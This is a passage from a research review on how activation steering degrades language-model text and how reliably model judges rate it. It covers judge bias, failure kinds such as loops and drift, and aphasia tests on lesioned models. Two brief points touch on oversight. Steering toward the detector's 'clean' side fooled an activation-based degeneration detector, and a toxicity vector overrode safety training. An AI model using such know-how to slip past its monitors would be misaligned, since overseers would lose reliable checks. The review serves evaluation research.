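Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that model judges showed at least as much halo as trained people. In a later check, judges and human raters scored the same English essays on the same separate traits, and no judge showed more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli therefore treats the comparison as unresolved. Asking for each score in a separate call reduced halo in five of the six judges tested. The median correlation between the leftover errors in different scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

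Running a judge several times helped less. Averaging more calls reduces random variation but not a judge's bias. Nine of the 12 judges were already fairly consistent after one call, and the other three after two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from the human scores than two trained people's scores were from each other.

### Texts that are hard for people and for judges

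Researchers often suggest sending difficult cases to people and leaving the rest to a model judge. This works only if the judge's ratings show which cases are difficult. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and judges have trouble with the same texts. It used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries.

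Cong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each rating from the quality of the summary, the severity of the rater and how hard it is to score highly on the dimension being rated. They then measured the leftover error, which is how far the actual rating was from the prediction. If the prediction is 3.2 and the rater gives a 5, the leftover error is 1.8. They counted a rating task as hard for a group if its average leftover error was above that group's median.

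| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |

Coherence was more often hard to rate for people than for model judges. Across all dimensions, the two groups' average residual errors were almost uncorrelated (Spearman's ρ = 0.089). When the comparison included only the three expert raters and the seven largest judges, agreement on summary quality was much better (ρ = 0.688), but the correlation for difficulty barely changed (ρ = 0.092).

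"Hard" here means that ratings departed from the pattern, not that they were wrong. The low figure for coherence could mean that the judges assess coherence easily, but it seems at least as likely that they all use the same crude standard, while people notice more and disagree about it. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), seven other judges correlated with human coherence ratings at only 0.48 to 0.58 on the same collection. Judges that agree about a steered answer may therefore all have missed something that people would disagree about.

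These results come from one collection and mostly from small models, but they are a reason to have people check a random sample of steered answers as well as the answers on which judges disagree.

### Judges that are consistent but disagree with people

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B rate 300 answers from a small version of GPT-2 three times each. Nine people rated the same answers for overall quality.

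| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average bias, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | +9.5 |

The judge whose scores were more repeatable agreed less with the human raters. Disagreement among the raters can't explain this, because the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. On writing questions the judges did even worse, with correlations of 0.156 and 0.132. Both judges are small, old models, and the answers were very short, so larger, newer judges would probably do better. But both judges scored answers from a weak model too highly, which would be a serious fault in a judge of damaged text.

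Some larger judges have a similar problem when they choose between two answers. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly consistent but chose the answer in one position about 62% of the time. Consistency alone doesn't make a judge useful, since a judge that always picked the first answer would be completely consistent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was very close to 50%. Anyone using a judge to compare steered and unsteered answers should still present each pair in both orders.

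A judge can also be consistent because it hardly distinguishes between texts. In the study by Han and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 59 of the 60 interpretations the highest score for coherence. In its explanations, it usually called a response logically cohesive if the response contained no contradictions or obvious errors of reasoning, a test that Answer D would pass.

Clearer instructions may not solve the problem either. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) identified the parts of a rubric that five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, applied differently, then had a model rewrite them. On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, averaged over the four dimensions, but their agreement with expert ratings didn't detectably change.

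### What transfers to steered text

Some of these results follow from arithmetic and apply to any text. A correlation can't reveal a constant bias, repeated calls to a judge can't remove one, and kappa depends on how many of the texts are incoherent. The size of each effect is harder to generalize. Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity changed between essay collections, and also changed on the same essays when the judge gave one overall score instead of five separate ones. A correction that works for essays is therefore unlikely to suit steered answers.

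Apparently nobody has compared holistic and incremental ratings of steered text. The incremental method could be harder to use on such text. Collapsed text may have no clear sentences to rate. In a loop, each repetition would count as a new fault, so the total would depend on when the model stopped. Raters who can't look ahead also can't tell drift from a brief aside.

It is also unknown whether current judges rate steered text too highly, or whether a halo effect leads them to report several kinds of damage when there is only one. Researchers could answer part of this by calculating agreement in Macocco and colleagues' check separately for each method and steering strength.

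### Choosing a rating design

The best-supported way to study damage in detail is to have people rate the text sentence by sentence, using a few broad categories of fault. Maimon and Tsarfaty's raters agreed more about whether a sentence had a cohesion or relevance problem than about the exact reason. For steered text, raters should also judge, after the last sentence, whether the whole answer served the user's request and, if not, where it left the topic for good. This would catch drift that looked like an aside at first. Counting a loop as one fault and recording the number of copies separately would keep it from dominating the results.

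One rater per text is too few. If individual raters are only as reliable as those in the study by Han and colleagues, averaging the scores of four raters would give an ICC of 0.79, and averaging five would give 0.83. Raters should see steered and unsteered answers in a random order, without knowing the steering strength.

A model judge can then rate the full set, with a separate call for each criterion. Han and Kim cite earlier work in which separate calls and representative examples tended to improve judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. Asking the judge to explain its answer first may not help, since Macocco and colleagues got better agreement with people when the judge gave its score before the explanation. Scoring first also made each rating much cheaper.

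The judge's scores also need to be compared with human ratings. In Sunkavalli's tests, adjusting for average severity with 10 human-scored essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. A small sample therefore gave most of the benefit, but a large error remained. For steered text, the sample should include every steering strength and examples of loops and drift, because a judge that does well on clean answers may fail on damaged ones. Rescoring the same sample whenever the judge changes would reveal a shift in severity. In the study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change, of 19 points, required about 100.

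## Failures found in steered text

The failures researchers describe in steered text fall into roughly six kinds. Some are rare or absent when the same model answers the same prompts without steering. Others are also common in unsteered text, and steering adds to them.

| Failure | What happens in the text | In unsteered text |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Details suit the target concept but are not in the source | Unclear |
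| Collapse | The text loops or stops forming words | Common on some tasks, such as long lists |
| Drift | Well-formed prose leaves its topic or story | Common in long texts |
| Intrusion | A voice from outside the text breaks in, such as a chatbot's in a story | Almost absent |
| Contradiction | Grammatical sentences contradict each other, or "she" becomes "I" | Apparently rare, but hardly studied |
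| Restart | The answer breaks off, admits a mistake and begins again | Absent for simple questions |

The kinds overlap, since a story can drift to another planet and then fall into a loop.

### Invented facts and repetition in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level, with steering strengths from −5 to 5. Quality fell substantially in every model when the strength exceeded about 2 in either direction.

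Steering damaged the summaries in two stages. First, the summaries included made-up facts that suited the target concept. Steering toward a positive tone, for example, sometimes added happy events that were not in the article. Under stronger steering, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the steering vector. At a strength of 5, even the topic scores fell, because the text was too damaged to have a recognizable topic.

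A steered model can invent facts in a summary that is still coherent. A judge that sees only the summary cannot detect them, even though they may be the first sign that the steering is too strong. The two stages, invented facts and then loss of coherence, were identified by reading examples rather than by counting. Unsteered models also invent details in summaries, so it is hard to tell how much of the invention was due to steering.

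The damage depended on the steering vector. Steering for sentiment led to more invented facts than steering for reading level, perhaps because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts. The toxicity vector caused the steepest decline, and the text often ended in loops of toxic words. Braun and colleagues think this happened because the vector had to override the models' safety training. Larger models' output degraded less at the same steering strengths. Prompting for the same traits instead of steering hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

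One attempted fix was to switch off steering for any token whose activation was already further toward the concept than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the intended effect.

### Collapse from steering in late layers

Which layer is steered also matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) steered seven models to answer in a different language, changing one layer at a time. The experiment covered the model's full depth for 20 combinations of a model and a direction (for example, one model from English to Chinese).

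All 20 broke down in late layers when the steering was strong enough. The median onset was about 75% of the way through the network, or around layer 24 in a 32-layer model. Repetition rose sharply there. In 19 of the 20, token entropy also fell, meaning the model was choosing from a narrower range of tokens. The last layer was clearly worse than the others in only 12.

Late layers may be fragile because few layers remain to correct the activation, which would fit the error-correction account by Finlayson and colleagues. The relative size of the change could also explain part of the pattern, since Srivastav points out that the same steering strength can change the activation by very different proportions in different layers.

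The models always picked the most probable token, which makes loops easy to produce. But the unsteered answers printed in the paper don't loop under the same settings, so this can't be the whole explanation. Answers were also limited to 40 tokens, so a loop had to start almost at once to be visible.

Random vectors of the same length seldom changed the language as much as the real ones, so the direction matters for the intended effect. This comparison doesn't establish whether late-layer collapse also needs a meaningful direction or whether any large vector would cause it.

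In another test, Qwen 3.5-2B answered 200 school science questions in English while a vector pushed it toward Chinese:

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Strong steering succeeded completely when measured only by the language of the output. Moderate steering mostly damaged the format of the answers. Of the 174 answers with a valid final choice, 92.5% were correct, about the same as without steering.

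### Loops without steering

Current models can also fall into loops without steering. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked four Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series. In the worst case, seven of eight answers looped. The smallest model listed 47 constellations mostly correctly, then gave "Volans" for entries 48 to 88.

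Across all eight prompts, 51 of 512 answers (about 10%) looped. The researchers already knew that several of these prompts were troublesome. When the same models listed the US states and the chemical elements instead, none of 128 answers looped.

Unsteered models can loop too, but a loop is probably a sign of steering if the unsteered model handles the same question easily. The baseline therefore needs the same prompts, length limit and method of picking tokens as the steered runs. Otherwise, if a steered model loops while listing constellations, researchers could blame the vector for a loop that would have happened anyway.

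### What a repetition penalty hides

Many studies suppress loops with a repetition penalty. Usually, the program divides the score of any token that has already appeared by the penalty (or multiplies it, if the score is negative) before converting the scores into probabilities. Suppose the only two candidates for the next token have scores of 20 and 18. The first would normally have a probability of 88%. If only the first has already appeared, a penalty of 1.1 cuts its probability to 55%, and a penalty of 1.2 cuts it to 21%.

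The penalty breaks up many loops, but it also discourages repetition that a text needs. Lazaridis and colleagues had one of the Gemma models write a Rust program with a penalty of 1.3. After using the correct command "writeln!", the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code became increasingly broken until the model reached the length limit. Its refusals also changed, from "I cannot help with that" to "I cannot help with thus". At a penalty of 1.15, the researchers saw no damage to the code.

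A repetition penalty can hide one kind of collapse, cause another, and change which failures look typical. In *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) steered Gemma-3-4B to rewrite prejudiced sentences about men and women. They saw loops such as "alalal" mainly at high steering strengths, and eliminated them by adding a repetition penalty and making sampling less random.

They then sorted 47 steered outputs by their main fault. Only two (4%) were classified as repetition and degeneration, and the printed example runs words together, as in "exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution". The largest group, with 25 outputs (53%), had changed the original sentence more than the task required. Without the penalty, the proportions might have been quite different. All 47 outputs were assigned a fault, and there is no such breakdown for unsteered outputs, so the percentages don't show which faults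 came from steering.

### Drift and intrusion in a long story

The *Typhoon* study by Wei and colleagues has the best evidence about drift, because it compared steered and unsteered versions of the same long task. Llama-3.2-3B continued its own text for 529 passages of up to 150 tokens, whose storminess was meant to follow the artist's ratings. The team compared four methods:

- No steering, with only a general instruction to continue the story.
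- Prompting, which added a description of the wind and sea for each passage.
- Static steering, which used whichever layer and strength had come closest to the target storminess in earlier tests.
- Adaptive steering, which wrote eight candidates with different layers and strengths, and kept the one that a classifier scored closest to the target.

A model judge decided whether each passage was degenerate, then assigned the degenerate ones to one or more classes. *Narrative drift* means the text leaves Conrad's fictional world, as in a passage where characters called Kael and Lyra stand under twin moons. *Incoherence* covers loops and garbled language such as "MacWhirr clingeth tao wreckage loshnin ship". *Assistant behaviour* means the text reads like a chatbot's reply instead of a story. In some passages, the model apologised for its previous responses or gave the number of a crisis hotline.

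| Method | Degenerate passages | Match with the target storminess (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | – |
| Prompting | 44% | 0.36 |
| Static steering | 65% | 0.80 |
| Adaptive steering | 58% | 0.96 |

Drift was common with all four methods, so most of it was not specific to steering. Incoherence was highest under static steering. Assistant behaviour appeared almost only in the two steered conditions, so it was the clearest sign of steering in this study.

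Static steering produced degenerate passages 65% of the time, compared with 50% for unsteered text, so it added only 15 percentage points. Reporting the 65% alone would overstate the damage from steering more than fourfold. Adaptive steering followed the target more closely than static steering and produced fewer degenerate passages, so the closer control did not increase the damage.

It is unclear why a vector for calm and stormy weather would make the model write like a chatbot. Violent scenes may have triggered its safety training, since one of the intrusions is a refusal to promote self-harm. But the prompted model also wrote violent scenes and hardly ever lapsed into chatbot text. Alternatively, steering may have weakened the effect of the instructions to write only story prose.

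The way adaptive steering chose passages may have caused some of the drift. The classifier tended to label drifted prose as calm, so when the target was calm weather, adaptive steering could choose a passage that had drifted away from the ship. When the team rejected degenerate candidates first, the match with the target got worse mainly when the target was calm weather.

The amount of drift also depended on the prompt, which listed Conrad's main characters and forbade any others. When the team removed these limits during adaptive steering, mentions of invented characters rose from 4.2% to 72.5% of all named-character mentions. The most common was Marlow, who narrates several of Conrad's other books. This kind of drift seems to come from the model's associations with Conrad rather than from the weather vector.

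Very long runs are less useful for measuring the effects of steering. When the model wrote 8,464 passages, 79–92% were degenerate across the unsteered and adaptively steered runs. The unsteered text was already so bad that steering could hardly make it worse.

The judge made mistakes in both directions. While preparing data for another experiment, the team had a second model check some of the judge's labels. The second model disagreed with 55 of 500 drift labels, 62 of 500 incoherent labels and 140 of 501 clean labels. The true rates of degeneration may therefore be higher than the judge's labels indicate. The judge also assessed each passage separately, so it could not detect contradictions between passages.

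All four methods used a repetition penalty of 1.2, which must have prevented some loops. It may also have caused misspelt names, which the judge counted as degenerate, because a story about Captain MacWhirr has to keep repeating his name and the penalty discourages this. The penalty can't easily explain the differences between methods, but it could account for part of the 50% degenerate rate without steering.

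### A detector trained on activations

Wei and colleagues also built a detector that reads the model's activations instead of its text. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of a passage to get a single vector h̄, then trained a classifier of the form

P(degenerate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h̄ + b)))

Here w contains one learned weight for each number in h̄, and b is a learned constant. The training data had 250 passages for each class of failure. The clean examples were 529 paragraphs by Conrad and 250 good passages by the model.

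The detector's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.998, depending on the class. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen degenerate passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But when the only clean examples were the model's own good passages, the detector classified 70% of Conrad's prose as degenerate.

The detector probably flagged Conrad's 1902 prose because a classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. Degenerate passages differ from the model's good prose in many ways, including unusual words and sentence structures, so a detector can learn to flag any text unlike the model's usual writing. Adding Conrad's paragraphs to the clean examples solved the problem for him, but the detector might still wrongly flag other authors. In a steering study, the same mistake would make an unusual style look like damage.

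Conrad's paragraphs probably also made the detector look more accurate, because it is presumably easier to tell his prose from a small language model's than to tell the model's good prose from its bad prose. With only the model's clean passages for comparison, the AUC was 0.86–0.99.

When at least two of ten recent passages were degenerate, generating again until a passage passed the detector raised the share of clean continuations by 14.6 percentage points. The gain was 19.0 points where the bad passages were mostly assistant behaviour, 11.6 where they were mostly drift and only 5.3 where they were mostly incoherent, which made loops and garbled text the hardest to recover from.

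Steering away from degeneration worked much less well. The vectors pointed from degenerate passages toward Conrad's paragraphs and were added while the model continued a damaged text. According to the detector, strong steering in the middle layers succeeded from every starting passage. But the judge rated 83% of continuations from degenerate passages as clean with no steering, 78% at the weakest strength and 10% at the strongest.

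The steering had apparently moved the activations to the side that the detector classifies as clean, regardless of how the text changed. This kind of detector is therefore a poor check on steering along a direction that affects its output, and someone still needs to read the text.

### Contradictions in grammatical sentences

Steered text can also stay grammatical and on topic while its sentences contradict each other. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues wanted such effects because they hoped strange prose would inspire artists. They made one steering vector from 60 pairs of passages, each with a plain version and a literary version modelled on the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. For other vectors, both versions were literary, but only one contained an impossible event.

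In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was steered while it wrote short stories of up to 400 tokens. The steering faded to zero over the first 200 tokens, because constant steering made the stories end in repetition. With one steering vector, the text stayed conventional until the strength reached about 7.5. Between 7.5 and 8, a model judge's score for strangeness rose from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, but coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7. With a second vector added at the next layer, strangeness was 2.0–3.3 and coherence generally didn't fall as far.

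In the stories steered with two vectors, the model wrote lines such as "The bus was late. The bus was early. The bus was now." One story changes from third to first person within a paragraph: "A single figure sat in the chair. I sit here." In another, Emily calls out "Emily?" and the reader can't tell how many characters have that name.

The example passages contain almost nothing like this, so the model didn't simply copy it. Vechtomova and colleagues think that one vector pushed the text toward coherent literary prose while the other made the events unstable. This is plausible, but replacing the second vector with a random one of the same length would be a useful test.

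When prompted to write fragmented or experimental prose instead, the model used ellipses, lower-case letters and broken sentences. The researchers conclude that prompting breaks the grammar, while steering breaks the meaning and leaves the grammar intact. But none of the three kinds of prompt asked for grammatical sentences that contradict each other, so a prompt that did might produce them too.

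Six people read 16 of the stories without knowing how the model had produced them. They rated stories steered with two vectors 3.75 out of 5 for strangeness on average, compared with 1.42 for unsteered stories. Yet average coherence was between 4.25 and 4.92 for every type of story, and nobody reported trouble following one. Readers of fiction may accept a contradiction as deliberate. They would probably be less accepting of one in advice about a closet, such as an instruction to hang the coats at the back followed by a statement that there are no coats.

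These faults seem specific to steering. The judge's score for disrupted syntax, which includes shifts of person, stayed at the minimum until the first vector was stronger than 6. But the score could easily miss subtler contradictions. In one story, written with the first vector reversed, Sarah walks back to her apartment after work, then sits outside it waiting for a bus home. The prose is so plain that the mistake is easy to overlook. Unsteered stories may contain similar mistakes, and counting them would show how many more steering adds.

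### Restarts

Some steered answers recover partway through. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that a model may break off, write something like "wait, that's not right" and start again, even though the steering is still on.

In one study, researchers asked five models 38 how-to questions, such as how to organise a closet. At every token, they added the direction of a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. They set the strength for each feature so that first attempts at an answer would average about 30 out of 100. A judge model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt on how well it answered the question and avoided the unrelated topic.

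In one example, steering Llama-3.3-70B with a feature for body positions made it write about standing, sitting and lying down instead of explaining probability. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation, though it included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8% its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of their answers. The judge found no restarts in 7,892 answers without steering. The effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, because vectors made from the titles of random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

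McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so these figures leave out answers in which the model returned to the question without saying so. They tried a second judge that looked for these silent recoveries, but its scores were too high. It gave the answers it scored highest for recovery an average of 8.2 out of 10, while a person gave them an average of 3.3. Some of those answers had never gone off topic.

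The experiments used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which probably prevented some loops. It may also have affected the number of restarts, because an answer stuck in a loop cannot restart and correct itself.

Restarts were most common at medium strengths. When the team tried ten strengths for Llama-3.3-70B, the restart rate peaked at 2.7%, at a strength slightly below the one used in the main experiment. This makes sense, since weakly steered text has nothing to correct and a strongly steered model cannot write a correction. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only about 226 answers at each strength, so the peak represents about six restarts, of which two or three were successful.

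#### What triggers a restart

A restart could be a response to the altered activations or just to the off-topic text. To find out, the team took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers and had the model continue them with steering off. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of comparable answers, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

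The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. Unsteered models probably never restarted on these questions because their answers stayed on topic.

A second experiment asked why the model stayed on topic after a restart, although the steering continued. It compared steered text in three situations:

| Situation | Average relevance score |
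|---|---|
| Steered from the beginning | 8.7 |
| Steered after a stretch of on-topic text by the unsteered model | 30.4 |
| Steered, after the model's own restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text in the context accounted for only about half of the improvement after a restart. The researchers suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that some internal process may resist the steering. Selection could also be a reason, because the 447 answers in this comparison were apparently all ones in which the restart had succeeded, so only the third group had been selected for success.

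Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to restarts. Switching off 26 autoencoder features that respond differently to on-topic and off-topic answers reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features that were about equally active gave 7.9%. But roughly half of the 26 were no more active during off-topic text than during on-topic text, so the set is not a simple detector of off-topic answers.

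#### Damage or repair

Suppose answer D, which begins with the closet and ends with a soup recipe, continued like this:

> Wait, that's not right. You asked about your closet. Once the clothes are sorted, hang the ones you wear every week at eye level and put the rest on the top shelf.

This answer is better than answer D because it gives the user a usable plan, but it is still worse than the unsteered answer because the user has to read a recipe first. A single coherence score could be high or low, depending on whether the judge gives more weight to the ending or to the detour. The answer would count as coherent under accounts of global coherence that allow digressions, because it returns to its purpose.

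Almost half of Llama-3.3-70B's restarts failed to improve the answer. When McKenzie and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that helped did not rise. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and about half of those restarts helped.

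Models can also get stuck restarting their answers, even without steering. Lazaridis and colleagues call this *doom looping*. One of their Gemma models produced thousands of tokens about the title of a single television episode, repeatedly rejecting its answer with a promise to list the titles correctly. Suppressing exact repetition mostly turned such loops into endless self-correction in different words, probably because the model had not learned the title. A count of repeated phrases would miss much of this reworded self-correction.

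Recording restarts separately is therefore better than treating them as good or bad. A study could report how much text came before the restart, the scores of the first and last attempts, and whether the model finished the answer. In the probability example, the first attempt scored 0 because of the steering, and the corrected attempt scored 75, so some of the damage remained.

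## Clinical language tests applied to damaged models

Clinicians who test people's language after a stroke record many separate symptoms, such as missing small words, invented words and off-topic remarks. Two patients with equally severe problems can therefore have very different results. A single coherence score for steered text lacks this detail, so clinical tests are an obvious source of better measures. Researchers have already tried these tests on language models they deliberately damaged, mostly by ablation.

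### Aphasia and its tests

*Aphasia* is a language impairment caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. Clinicians distinguish its types by how fluently people speak, how well they understand others and whether they can repeat what they hear. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases without small words or word endings, but they understand speech fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little of substance, use wrong words and have trouble understanding speech. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, struggle to find words, while those with conduction aphasia mainly have trouble repeating what they hear.

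The Western Aphasia Battery, one of the most common tests, combines four scores into an *Aphasia Quotient* out of 100:

AQ = 2 × (spontaneous speech + comprehension + repetition + naming)

After scaling, spontaneous speech counts for up to 20 points and each of the others for up to 10. A quotient below 93.8 indicates aphasia. The quotient measures only severity, so clinicians need the separate scores to tell which type of aphasia a person has.

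Roll, Kries and colleagues (2025), in *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)*, adapted a shorter clinical test for models that only read and write text. Three of its four parts have correct answers. The model chooses a word from a list, answers yes or no to questions such as "Do you cut the grass with an axe?", and copies words or sentences exactly. In the fourth part, it responds to prompts such as "Tell me about your first job" in three to five sentences. A rater then marks each of 19 symptoms as present or absent. Here are some of them, with the battery's own examples:

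| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Anomia (trouble finding words) | "I can't find the word for that." |
| Semantic paraphasia (a wrong word) | "I used a fork to eat my soup." |
| Neologism (an invented word) | "I need to buy a blorf from the store." |
| Missing function words | "I going store." |
| Perseveration (inappropriate repetition) | "The ball, the ball, the ball" |
| Empty speech | "You know, stuff and things." |
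| Off-topic | "I like ice cream", when the topic is something else |

Experts don't agree much about these symptoms. Five speech-language pathologists rated 561 texts, 306 from people with aphasia and 255 from damaged models. Two or three of them rated each of 82 texts, and their average Cohen's kappa, weighted toward common symptoms, was only 0.286. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the battery's model judge, reached 0.255 against the experts' majority rating. Roll and colleagues call this comparable, but a majority rating is usually more consistent than one person's, so the comparison probably makes Gemini look a little better than it is.

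The agreement scores also depend heavily on how they are averaged. A plain average over all 19 symptoms gives 0.794 for Gemini and 0.061 for the experts, because some symptoms never occurred, and these counted as perfect agreement for Gemini and as no agreement for the experts.

### Random damage to small models

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) used this battery to compare damaged models with people. The researchers damaged five models of about a billion parameters each, one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Of the seven kinds of matrix, four belong to attention and three to the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token separately. They damaged each matrix by setting a random 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights, or all of them, to zero.

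Gemini scored 112,426 outputs from the damaged models and 6,000 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. There were 1,000 transcripts for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from healthy speakers. All the symptoms appeared in the models, but in very different proportions.

| Symptom | AphasiaBank speakers | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
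| Anomia | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Off-topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also tended to occur together in people, but mostly not in the models. In the texts the pathologists rated, 33 pairs of symptoms were clearly associated in people and only three in models.

However, much of the difference between the damaged models and people existed before the damage. On the open prompts, the rate of loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers averaged 33.4% in damaged models, 32.3% in intact ones and 14.2% in people telling stories. The models always picked the most probable token and had no repetition penalty, which makes loops likely in any small model. Many of the lesions were mild, so the average understates the effect of the severe ones. One model with damage in its first layer wrote "the" over and over, and another, asked which object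 is used for cutting, answered with the invented word "kneec".

Zeroing weights had almost no effect beyond about 70% of the way through the network, whereas Srivastav found that strong steering there caused collapse. This may be because zeroing a late matrix removes only part of what one layer would have added, while steering there adds a large vector with few layers left to correct it. A map of where ablation damages a model is therefore a poor guide to where steering is safe.

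Damage to attention and to the feed-forward part produced slightly different profiles. The largest difference was in unclear meaning, which was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage. These differences show up only in averages. A classifier given the symptom profile of a single damaged model identified the damaged part only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The results for single symptoms also depend on which model is the judge. When a Qwen model rescored 500 of the outputs, its agreement with Gemini was close to chance (κ = 0.026). A Gemma model's agreement was higher on another 300 (κ = 0.455). Roll and colleagues therefore rely on whole profiles more than on any one symptom.

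### Damage aimed at a type of aphasia

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to produce particular types of aphasia in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary model, while each layer of OLMoE has 64 small networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token.

They trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They ranked the components by how strongly this training acted on their weights, then overwrote the top 0.5% to 2% in the original models with random values. They tested the damaged models on the items of the Western Aphasia Battery that can be given as text.

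The Aphasia Quotient fell steadily as the targeted damage increased. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen components also lowered it, but by less. OLMoE's response to "How are you today?" was "YES, I am doing well today" after random damage and just "Yes" after damage meant to mimic Broca's aphasia.

Wang and colleagues interpret the larger drop as evidence that they had found components linked to aphasia, but the same result would follow if the ranking had picked out components that matter for all language. A fairer control would be to train a third copy on healthy speakers' transcripts and damage the components that ranked highest there. The quotient is no help in distinguishing the two explanations, because it reduces the profile to one severity score. The clinical cut-off of 93.8 is little help either, because the baseline scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so even a tiny loss would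 count as aphasia.

### Steering toward aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest of these studies to steering, because it tried both ablation and steering vectors. A broken model may produce text unlike any human speech, which was a problem for the earlier work. To address this, the researchers trained a classifier with a separate class for these *model scrambles*, such as stray brackets, endless commas and a chatbot's stock apologies. The other classes were healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and conduction or anomic aphasia, which are hard to tell apart without a repetition test.

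For the ablation experiments, they searched for attention heads to switch off:

1. They switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how probable the classifier then considered the target type.
2. They switched off more and more heads in that order until the probability passed 0.5.
3. They restored every head they could without the probability dropping to 0.5 or below.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. With 101 attention heads turned off, Llama-2-13B-chat retold Cinderella as "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." The classifier labeled this Broca's aphasia, though most readers would probably call it gibberish. The success rate is partly a result of using the same classifier to guide the search and score its results, but human experts agreed with the classifier's labels for 90% of the answers.

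The damage carried over to new prompts, but only one of 184 answers to them showed the type of aphasia that the researchers had aimed for. Open answers from intact models typically showed none of the battery's 19 symptoms, while those from damaged models showed a median of 2.7.

The researchers made difference-of-means steering vectors from the transcripts of patients and healthy speakers. They chose the weakest strength that produced the target type on one task, then used it on six other prompts. Two experts labelled the answers from seven models, and an answer counted as showing a type if either expert gave it that label.

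| Steered toward | Answers to new prompts | Labelled Broca's | Labelled Wernicke's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | 76 | 44 | 9 |
| Wernicke's aphasia | 77 | 13 | 44 |

Steering therefore produced the same type of aphasia on new prompts, although accepting either expert's label makes the counts somewhat generous. The vector's direction also mattered. With vectors as long as a typical activation, the classifier detected aphasia in 23% of settings for the real vector and 5% for random ones. But the vectors for the two types were very similar, with a typical cosine between 0.79 and 0.90, so most of what each one added was common to both.

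The experts agreed well on the steered answers (κ = 0.76). A general model judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, matched at least one expert on 55% of the answers, and the much smaller classifier did so on 65%. The judge did worst on the 77 answers that the experts called scrambled, matching them on only 23, compared with 51 for the classifier. A study that uses a model judge to name the kind of damage in steered text could easily mislabel the worst texts.

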